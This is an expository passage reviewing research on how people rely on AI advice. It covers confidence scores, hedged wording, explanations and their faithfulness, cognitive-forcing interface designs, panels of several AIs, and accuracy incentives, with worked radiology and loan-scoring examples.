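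People may also notice the confidence without acting on it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task but showed people both the model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people believe more strongly that a prediction was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it, while the stated accuracy and the accuracy they had observed did. However, the experiment compared models that were generally more or less confident, so it doesn't settle whether people can use one model's confidence to decide which of its answers to follow. The dot experiment suggests that they can, at least when they get constant feedback.

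### When the person and the AI disagree

An AI's confidence is most useful to a radiologist when she disagrees with its finding. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Take the Wheel* that when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance as a guide to correctness. They ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and worked with 16 AI systems built by competitors. In one part of each game, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers and confidence scores of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. A researcher watched the recordings and noted what the teams said they based their decisions on.

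When the available answers conflicted and at least one was right, teams that went by confidence chose correctly about half the time. The paper gives 52.3% in its main text and 54.5% in an appendix. The second figure comes from only about 11 choices, six of them right, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. The teams also chose when to go by confidence, and may have done so mainly when they had no better way to decide. The finding is a good reason to check whether an AI's confidence helps people choose between conflicting answers, but it doesn't establish that confidence is generally a poor guide in those cases.

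An AI is normally somewhat less accurate on the cases where a person disagrees with it than it is overall. In the earlier example, the second AI is right on 95% of the films it marks 95%. If each film calls for a yes-or-no answer and the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree on about 19 of those 60 films, and the AI will be right on about 17 of the 19, or 89%. The percentage falls because the radiologist also gave most of the AI's right answers. On the films marked 57.5%, the AI will be right in only about 37% of disagreements, so it is probably wrong when she disagrees with it.

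This effect makes the AI less accurate in disagreements, but its confidence still separates good advice from bad (89% against 37%). If the quiz AIs' confidence really was close to useless, there must be another cause. Gor and colleagues argue that confidence scores worked within each system but were not comparable between systems. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had produced the two scores in different ways, so the higher score didn't indicate the better answer. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI, which probably made confident mistakes more common than in ordinary work.

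A developer can test for both problems by comparing confidence with correctness separately for the cases where people and the AI disagree. If a product combines several models, the developer should first convert their scores to a common scale.

### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in sentences, and small changes in wording can greatly affect what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

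| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People responded strongly to the difference between doubt and certainty, but less predictably to phrases in between. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, yet their rates differ by 32 percentage points. Some of this difference may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

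Hedges can also make people reject useful advice. The chat models in the study expressed doubt most often, by far, with "I'm not sure", and people almost never relied on answers that began that way. If such answers are right 57.5% of the time, the radiologist who is right on 70% of films loses nothing by rejecting them. But a patient who can only guess among four possible answers would be right 25% of the time, and would do much better to accept the AI's answer.

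A chatbot's wording may also fail to show how confident the model is in its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People's confidence matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did, and it distinguished right from wrong answers less well. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers chose the type of explanation to suit the model's internal confidence, although people's confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'. The models in both studies are now old, so developers should repeat these tests with their current model.

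### Choosing a number, a band or words

An exact number is best for people who have information of their own, because they can compare it with their own confidence. It can mislead them if the developer displays the model's raw score, which is often poorly calibrated, or if the hospital's cases differ from those used for calibration. It also encourages people to compare systems, and those comparisons may be meaningless, as in the quiz.

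Coarse bands are quicker to read, and in the fact-checking experiment a three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability. But badly placed boundaries can hide useful differences. If one band covered 50% to 100%, the radiologist would see the same label on the second AI's 95% and 57.5% films, and her best score would drop from 85 to 80. A boundary at 70%, her own accuracy, would keep the full benefit. The same boundary could mislead a trainee who is right on only half of films, because she should accept the AI's findings in both bands but might take a "low confidence" label as a reason to reject them. A designer who serves both could label each band with its actual accuracy ("right on 57% of films like this") instead of "high" or "low".

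Words fit into a conversation well, but they are the hardest of the three to control. If the chatbot chooses its own phrases, "fairly sure" may accompany answers that are right 60% of the time in one conversation and 90% in another. The developer can instead assign a fixed phrase to each range of calibrated probabilities and measure how often people follow advice given with each phrase. If people follow "fairly sure" advice half as often as its accuracy warrants, the developer can change the phrase or put the percentage beside it.

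## Choosing explanations, and the explainability expert's job

A confidence score gives a radiologist nothing to check. An explanation adds reasons why the AI gave its answer, or why the answer is correct. Developers hoped that people would notice bad reasons and reject the advice that came with them. In most experiments people didn't, and the explanations that did help were mainly those that made the answer quicker to check.

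| Kind of explanation | Example | What a person can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | A heat map marks the part of the film that most influenced the AI | Whether the AI responded to the lung or to something irrelevant |
| Similar past cases | The AI shows three earlier films it rates as most alike, with their diagnoses | Whether those films really resemble this one |
| What would change the result (a counterfactual explanation) | "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been $200 lower" | Whether the bank has the right figures, and whether the change is possible |
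| Cited sources | A chatbot links its answer about a dose to the drug's leaflet | Whether the leaflet supports the answer |
| Written reasons | "Pneumonia is likely because the patient has a fever and the lower right lung is cloudy" | Whether each statement is true and the conclusion follows |

A chatbot's written reasons are easy to misread because they are arguments for its answer and may not describe how the model reached it. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its reasons as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

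### Why explanations disappointed

In early studies, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people judged 51% of reviews correctly alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone judged 87% correctly. With an AI that good, people score higher simply by accepting more of its advice.

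Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

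On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of both its correct and incorrect advice.

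Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge the reviews it got wrong correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

The researchers also tried an adaptive design, which added the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but those who doubted its answer still had to work out the right one, and decisions were not significantly more accurate.

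In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from the previous decade and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate. They add that both very technical and very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

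### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people were making a reasonable choice in these experiments. Reading an argument about an exam question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question. Such an explanation doesn't reduce the time and effort needed to check the advice, so people have little reason to use it.

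They tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but tracing the highlighted route through it is fairly quick.

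In a second experiment, the AI gave its route in words ("left, left, up, right") instead of drawing it. The words contained the same information but were harder to follow. People accepted more wrong answers than with the drawn route, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the drawn line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the true rate may not be zero.

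Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, extend this argument to explanations in general. They claim that explanations help a person and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Their table of past research lists 29 tasks from published studies. The explanation allowed verification in five of these tasks, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In three of the other 24, people with AI help may also have outperformed both, but any such advantage also appeared without explanations. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

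The same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to answer where Einstein was born. But highlighting the most enthusiastic sentence in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

X-rays and loans are usually more like the film review. A heat map that marks something outside the lung should make a radiologist suspicious, but one that marks a cloudy patch could accompany either a right or a wrong finding. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". A careful person may also reject a correct answer that the AI reached for the wrong reason. Predictions about the future are harder still to check. No explanation lets a loan officer verify today that a borrower will repay next year. She can only check what the prediction is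 based on, such as the borrower's recorded income.

### What a check is worth

A simple formula shows when someone will bother to check:

value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × loss from accepting an error × share of errors the check catches

Suppose an AI misreads 10% of films, and accepting an error is as bad for the radiologist as spending 5 units of effort. A check that catches every error is then worth 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 units of effort per film. She will skip the check if she has to study the whole film again, which takes 0.90 units, but she will do it if an explanation reduces the effort to 0.40.

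But an explanation can also change how often she thinks the AI is wrong. If it is so convincing that she puts the error rate at 4%, the check seems worth only 0.20, less than even its low cost of 0.40, so she stops checking.

| | Apparent value of a check | Cost of a check | What she does | Errors accepted per 100 films | Effort and losses per 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.50 | 0.90 | Skips it | 10 | 50 |
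| Explanation makes checking easier | 0.50 | 0.40 | Checks | 0 | 40 |
| Explanation makes checking easier but also persuades her | 0.20 | 0.40 | Skips it | 10 | 50 |

The persuasive explanation cancels the whole benefit of the cheaper check. At a perceived error rate of 8%, the check seems worth exactly what it costs. An explanation that lowered her estimate from 10% to 9% would do no harm here, because the check would still seem worth its cost.

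Even an easy check may not be worth making if it misses too many errors. If a heat map exposes only one error in five, using it to check a film is worth 0.10, compared with 0.50 if it exposes every error. The radiologist also has to correct the errors she finds. If that means studying the film from scratch, at a cost of 0.90, it adds an average of 0.09 per film. The total cost is then 0.49, so even a heat map that exposes every error is barely worth using.

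The formula uses the loss she herself feels. If much of the harm falls on the patient and her own loss from an error is only 3, the check is worth 0.30 to her and she will skip it. Personal stakes also mattered in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

People don't literally do this sum, and the maze experiments support the direction of the effects more than any particular numbers. The formula also leaves out the radiologist's view of her own ability, which Liao notes in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* can change as she works with an AI. A fluent explanation might therefore lead her to defer by making her doubt her own reading, even if her opinion of the AI stayed the same.

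### Reasons and sources in chatbot answers

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with an experiment on 308 people, which separated the effect of a chatbot's reasons from that of its sources. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional chatbot, Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers produced these answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in mid-2024. Some gave only a verdict, while others added a paragraph of reasons, three links or both.

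| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Reasons | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Reasons and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without reasons or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding reasons raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

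Reasons also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without reasons or sources, people said they would ask one about 65% of the wrong answers. With reasons, the figure fell to 28%, almost the same as for right answers.

Checking the sources also took time. People who opened one spent about two minutes on the question, compared with one minute for those who didn't, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening a source was voluntary, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were likelier to open one. The links in the study led to real and mostly accurate pages, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Such links could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

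Sources alone were best for catching errors, but that doesn't make them the best choice for every product. If people kept responding at these rates, sources alone would give higher overall accuracy than both only when the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Always accepting its answers would score 90%, so the larger problem would be under-reliance. However, the experiment didn't test a more accurate chatbot, which people might well trust more.

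Some of the chatbot's wrong answers came with reasons that contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose reasons contradicted themselves, and 83% of those whose reasons were consistent. Only three questions produced contradictions, so something else about those questions may have caused the difference. The result still fits the account based on the effort of verification, because a reader can find a contradiction without consulting another source. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions, which would make this check even easier.

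### When people accept the advice but not the reasons

Many questions people bring to an AI have no verifiable answer. Someone who asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children may want to know which values lie behind the recommendation. They may agree with the recommendation but reject the reasons for it, or the other way round.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used it to infer which option each person would favour in eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then compared three AI advisers. For someone who values family above career, the advisers might have argued as follows:

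- Keep the family time, because your children need you there (matching decision and reason).
- Keep the family time, because refusing now leaves you free for a bigger promotion later (matching decision only).
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your family (matching reason only).

When people chose an AI adviser to consult, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. They may have liked hearing the case for the other option in terms they cared about. But the preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. People were also warier of giving the AI a larger role, refusing all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one and in 38% when it would act for them.

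The experiment had no right answers, and it measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed its advice. Participants never said which option they would have taken, so some may have disagreed with the decision the questionnaire assigned to them. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who records only whether people accept a recommendation will miss whether they accept the assumptions behind it. A patient may accept an AI's advice to have an operation while rejecting its assumption that living longer matters more to her than staying independent. She may then disagree with later choices the AI bases on that assumption.

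### The explainability expert's procedure

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, describe the problem that an explainability expert has to solve. Researchers publish hundreds of new explanation methods a year, often without saying who should use them or for what, and a method that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a doctor. The expert's work has five steps:

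1. Name the audience and the question it needs answered.
2. Choose the form of explanation that answers this question with the least effort.
3. Check that the explanation reflects what the model computed.
4. Test whether it improves people's decisions.
5. Record its limits.

The first two steps can lead to several explanations of the same result. Suppose a bank's model starts every loan applicant at 60 points. It adds 1 point for each $100 of monthly income, and subtracts 2 for each $100 of monthly debt payments and 10 for each payment missed in the past year. It recommends approval at 50 points or more. An applicant who earns $2,400 a month, pays $900 towards debts and has missed two payments scores 60 + 24 − 18 − 20 = 46, so the model recommends refusal. The loan officer agrees and refuses the loan.

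| Audience | Its question | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (the decision-maker) | Should I follow this recommendation? | "The two missed payments decided this result. Without either one, the score would be 56." Links lead to both payment records. |
| Applicant (the person affected) | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do? | "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been $700 or less, or if you had missed only one payment. Tell us if our records are wrong." |
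| Auditor | Does the model treat applicants fairly? | The full scoring rule, refusal and repayment rates for different groups, and how often officers overrule the model |

The officer's explanation reduces the work of checking, because she can open two records instead of rereading the whole file. The $700 figure would be much less useful to her, since it doesn't help her judge whether this applicant would repay, but it gives the applicant a target he can plan for. An expert should leave out changes the applicant can't make, such as being older, and check whether the law entitles him to more detail. The auditor needs information about many applications, because a single refusal can't reveal a pattern of discrimination.

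### Checking an explanation against the model

With this scoring rule, the third step takes seconds. The expert enters debt payments of $700, gets 60 + 24 − 14 − 20 = 50 points and confirms that the recommendation changes to approval. The same test works for counterfactual explanations of far more complicated models, because it only requires rerunning the model with the new figures.

For a heat map, the expert can blank out the highlighted area and see whether the AI's finding changes more than when she blanks out another area of the same size. This test is necessary because popular methods for finding influential features, such as LIME and SHAP, only approximate what a complex model does. Written reasons from a language model are the hardest to check. Kim and colleagues warn that even developers struggle to tell whether such reasons reflect how the model reached its answer, especially without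 access to its inner workings.

Experts disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to someone making a single decision, as long as the explanation helps them verify the answer. A valid route through a maze proves that the AI chose the right exit, even if it found that exit some other way. That reasoning applies to a loan officer who opens a payment record and finds a mistake in it, but not to an applicant who pays off debts because the bank told him to and is then refused again, or to an auditor who has to know how the model works.

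Faithfulness can also conflict with other aims. Liao and colleagues point out that a complete explanation may overwhelm the reader, and that explanations can't stay the same across similar cases if the model treats those cases differently. An engineer looking for a fault will usually want the faithful explanation, while a layperson may accept a less accurate one if it is short enough to use.

### Testing decisions, not preferences

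People's preferences for one explanation over another can be as misleading as their preferences for one adviser over another. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.5 out of 7 when the chatbot gave reasons and 3.9 when it gave only sources. They also accepted more of the wrong answers when given reasons, so the format they rated higher misled them more often.

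Bansal and colleagues chose their method for highlighting words partly because human judges had ranked it best, but it didn't make decisions significantly more accurate. They also selected some highlights by hand, expecting better explanations to help more. Of the people who saw these on beer reviews, 70% called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions weren't significantly more accurate. The researchers also predicted that their adaptive design would improve performance, and the results didn't support that.

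Some researchers ask people to guess the AI's output from its explanation instead of testing the decisions they make with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that people guessed almost equally well with different kinds of explanation. They also found that neither these guesses nor ratings of trust and preference reliably predict how people perform on realistic tasks.

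Liao and colleagues surveyed explainability experts and ordinary users about what makes a good explanation, and found some differences between the two groups. But the surveys measured opinions, and none of these studies compared experts' rankings of explanations with users' decisions, so we don't yet know how well experts' preferences predict what helps. The failed predictions are a reason to treat an expert's favourite design as a guess until someone has tested it.

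The most useful comparison is between people who see the explanation and people who see only the recommendation and its confidence, with results reported separately for right and wrong advice. For the loan officer, the expert could plant mistakes in some payment records and count how many she finds with each version of the screen.

The last step is to record the explanation's limits where the people who depend on it will see them. In the bank's case, the expert might note that the explanation helps officers find mistakes in payment records but can't show whether an applicant will repay, and that only experienced officers took part in the test. The expert should also record which version of the model they checked. If the bank retrains the model and it gives debt payments more weight, an applicant who reduces his payments to $700 may still not qualify.

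## Slowing people down, reordering the advice and paying for accuracy

An explanation that makes errors easy to spot won't help a radiologist who doesn't read it. One remedy is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Doctors use similar steps to avoid snap diagnoses, such as working through a checklist or explicitly ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI. They argued that people usually decide whether to follow an AI based on a rough opinion of it, rather than by examining each recommendation.

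### Why the order of advice matters

Several forcing designs delay the AI's advice because of anchoring, the pull of a starting figure on later judgements. Suppose a patient starts with an even chance of pneumonia. The radiologist would put the chance at 20% from the film alone, while an AI using separate evidence puts it at 80%. The two estimates cancel out, so the Bayesian benchmark is 50%.

Now suppose she moves only 40% of the way from the first figure she considers towards the second. If she makes her own estimate first, she moves from 20% up to 44%. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she moves from 80% down to 56%. In a hospital that treats patients at 50% or above, the order alone determines whether this patient gets treatment.

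Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) add in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that people who see advice immediately may engage with the case more superficially. Answering before seeing the advice guards against this, but it anchors the radiologist on her own answer rather than the AI's. This helps when her answer is right and hurts when only the AI is right.

### The first experiment on cognitive forcing with AI

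Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestions with an explanation, in one version alongside the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three further designs used cognitive forcing:

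- Advice on request: people saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button.
- Answer first: people chose without help, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
- Forced wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestions.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
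|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people were still right far less often than they would have been working alone. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so designers can't use this experiment to choose among them.

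Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this difference, and rounding makes it imprecise, but a loss of that size would cancel most of the gain from resisting wrong advice.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). On average, they also rated these designs slightly lower for trust and preference, but the differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a design less did better when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may therefore reject the version that best protects customers from bad advice.

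The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among the higher-scoring half of participants. In the other half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

The evidence for this is mixed. In choosing which ingredient to remove, the two groups improved almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers also analysed each group separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other. People who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated the two about the same.

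### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tested two ways of delaying advice in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs they saw the AI's answer immediately, and for the other half they could press a key to see it.

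People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. They may have asked mainly when they were unsure, so the result doesn't show that asking makes people more receptive. In the second experiment, people could also ask for the AI's similarity rating, such as 25%. Those who asked followed the AI less than people who saw the rating immediately, and their over-reliance fell.

In the third experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it differed from their answer. They followed it less often than people who saw it immediately. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice and less confident when they accepted correct advice.

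None of the designs significantly improved overall accuracy. With an AI this accurate, a general reluctance to follow it makes people reject a lot of good advice. Suppose someone judges 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. In 1,000 pairs, they will disagree with the AI about 245 times, and the AI will be right in 185 of them. If a design makes people reject right and wrong advice at the same rate in these disagreements, it causes about three errors for every one it prevents.

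Advice on request has a further weakness. Someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to press the button.

### Partial explanations and questions

A partial explanation gives some of the reasoning and leaves the person to finish it. For example, an AI might outline a suspicious area on a film without interpreting it. The radiologist then has to do that herself, which is more work than agreeing with a complete argument.

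De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025 as a form of cognitive forcing. In a later summary, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that the effect varied with need for cognition, much as in the meal experiment, and with task difficulty. People engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

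This limits where partial explanations can help. A radiologist may finish the reasoning on a film she could have read anyway, but defer to the AI on a difficult one, where she is least likely to notice its mistakes. De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's advice could help a novice learn to reason independently, but that an expert who can already evaluate the advice may find this tedious.

An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers, such as "What would you expect to see if this were not pneumonia?" Such a question gives the radiologist no verdict to anchor on. De Jong cites a published list of Socratic questions like this for clinical decisions, but the list isn't evidence that they improve diagnoses. If the AI is right and the radiologist would have been wrong alone, she also loses the benefit of its answer unless the screen shows it afterwards.

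### Changing the advice to suit the person's trust

A forcing step that helps people who trust the AI too much can hurt those who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed what people saw based on how much each person trusted the AI at that moment.

Participants were either members of the public answering school science questions or doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each worked through 30 problems, first answering alone and then seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence before deciding. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

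These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. Those whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers tested each measure separately on the science questions with a well-calibrated AI, on the same questions with an overconfident AI, and on the doctors' diagnoses.

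| | Supporting explanation when trust was low | Counter-argument when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the error it targeted | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 10–23% (over-reliance) |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

The paper's headline claim of up to 38% less inappropriate reliance is the best of three results, and applies only when trust was low and the person and the AI initially disagreed. Across all disagreements, the improvements were generally smaller. The paper calculates "total inappropriate reliance" by adding the over-reliance rate to the under-reliance rate, so the 38% is not a reduction in the share of all decisions that went wrong.

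Showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate, and showing counter-arguments on every problem was less useful than showing them only when trust was high. The two adaptive measures also worked in the same session without interfering with each other.

The experiment has some weaknesses. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, so some of its benefit may have come from the delay. The measures may also have changed people's trust, in which case the low-trust moments in the two groups came from different mixtures of people and problems. Each group had only 20 or 30 participants.

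Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses on their own with the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was low, showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice had little effect. That message was untrue, because the AI was doing no extra thinking. A real product could ask people to take another look instead.

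The adaptive explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42% with the adaptive explanations and 56% without them. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44% with them and 65% without.

The main obstacle is measuring how much someone trusts the AI. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome in a busy clinic. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from past answers and results. The estimates correlated only moderately with participants' ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and often missed the moments of high or low trust. Most of these methods also require data on whether the AI was right, which a clinic may not have for weeks.

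High trust is sometimes justified. If an AI is right 98% of the time, arguing against its answers whenever a doctor trusts it could make her decisions worse. A better trigger would be the gap between her trust and the AI's reliability on that kind of case. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that someone could use such a system to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that it is tracking their trust.

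### Advice from several AIs

Another way to make people reconsider is to show them a second AI that might disagree with the first. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this on 348 people in Japan. Each person judged 50 cases from one of three tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

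People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but the difference was not significant on the reoffending task. With five AIs, people were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect on reliance than their number did. These are the results with three AIs:

| Task | Switched to right advice: AIs unanimous | Switched to right advice: AIs split | Kept right answer against wrong advice: AIs unanimous | Kept right answer against wrong advice: AIs split |
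|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the AIs were unanimous, people accepted more correct advice (meaning the majority's answer) but also abandoned more of their own correct answers. When one of five AIs disagreed, people were less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. A three–two split didn't improve accuracy on any task, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that it confused people.

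Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree. When they split two to one, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. But the AIs in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes, and treating their agreement as three independent opinions would be correlation neglect.

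Tsuchiya and Baba believe that social pressure also played a part, and some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority. The statistical evidence is weaker, as only 3 of the 18 correlations between people's impressions of the AIs and their switching were significant, and average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance.

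A designer who shows people advice from several AIs should therefore find out how often the AIs make the same mistakes, and tell people how often a unanimous answer is right. Choosing AIs that use different evidence would help more than adding another trained on the same data.

### Paying for accuracy and assigning blame

An employer can leave the screen unchanged and pay people for accuracy, so that they earn less when they accept wrong advice. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance. In the radiology experiment, however, a $120 accuracy bonus did not significantly change how the AI affected decisions.

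One likely reason is that paying people can make them try harder but can't give them knowledge they lack. Anyone can find the way out of a maze by spending longer on it, but trying harder wouldn't have helped the radiologists work out how much the AI's predictions overlapped with what they had already seen. Rewards are therefore most promising where people can find the AI's errors but don't bother to look.

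The reward must also be large enough to change what people do. If an AI is wrong on 10% of films and rereading a film takes effort that the radiologist values at 0.90 units, rereading is worthwhile only if she would lose more than 9 units from an error. A bonus that raised this loss from 5 to 8 units would not change her behaviour. Prizes for the best performers can be especially weak incentives, because most people don't expect to win. The prize in the meal experiment was only $3 for the top performer in each batch, so participants may have relied on the AI more casually than people would at work.

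Employers often can't pay for accuracy on every case because they don't know the right answer. They could instead pay ten times the bonus on a random tenth of cases, which specialists would review. For someone who doesn't mind the uncertainty, the average reward for care is the same as if every case earned the normal bonus.

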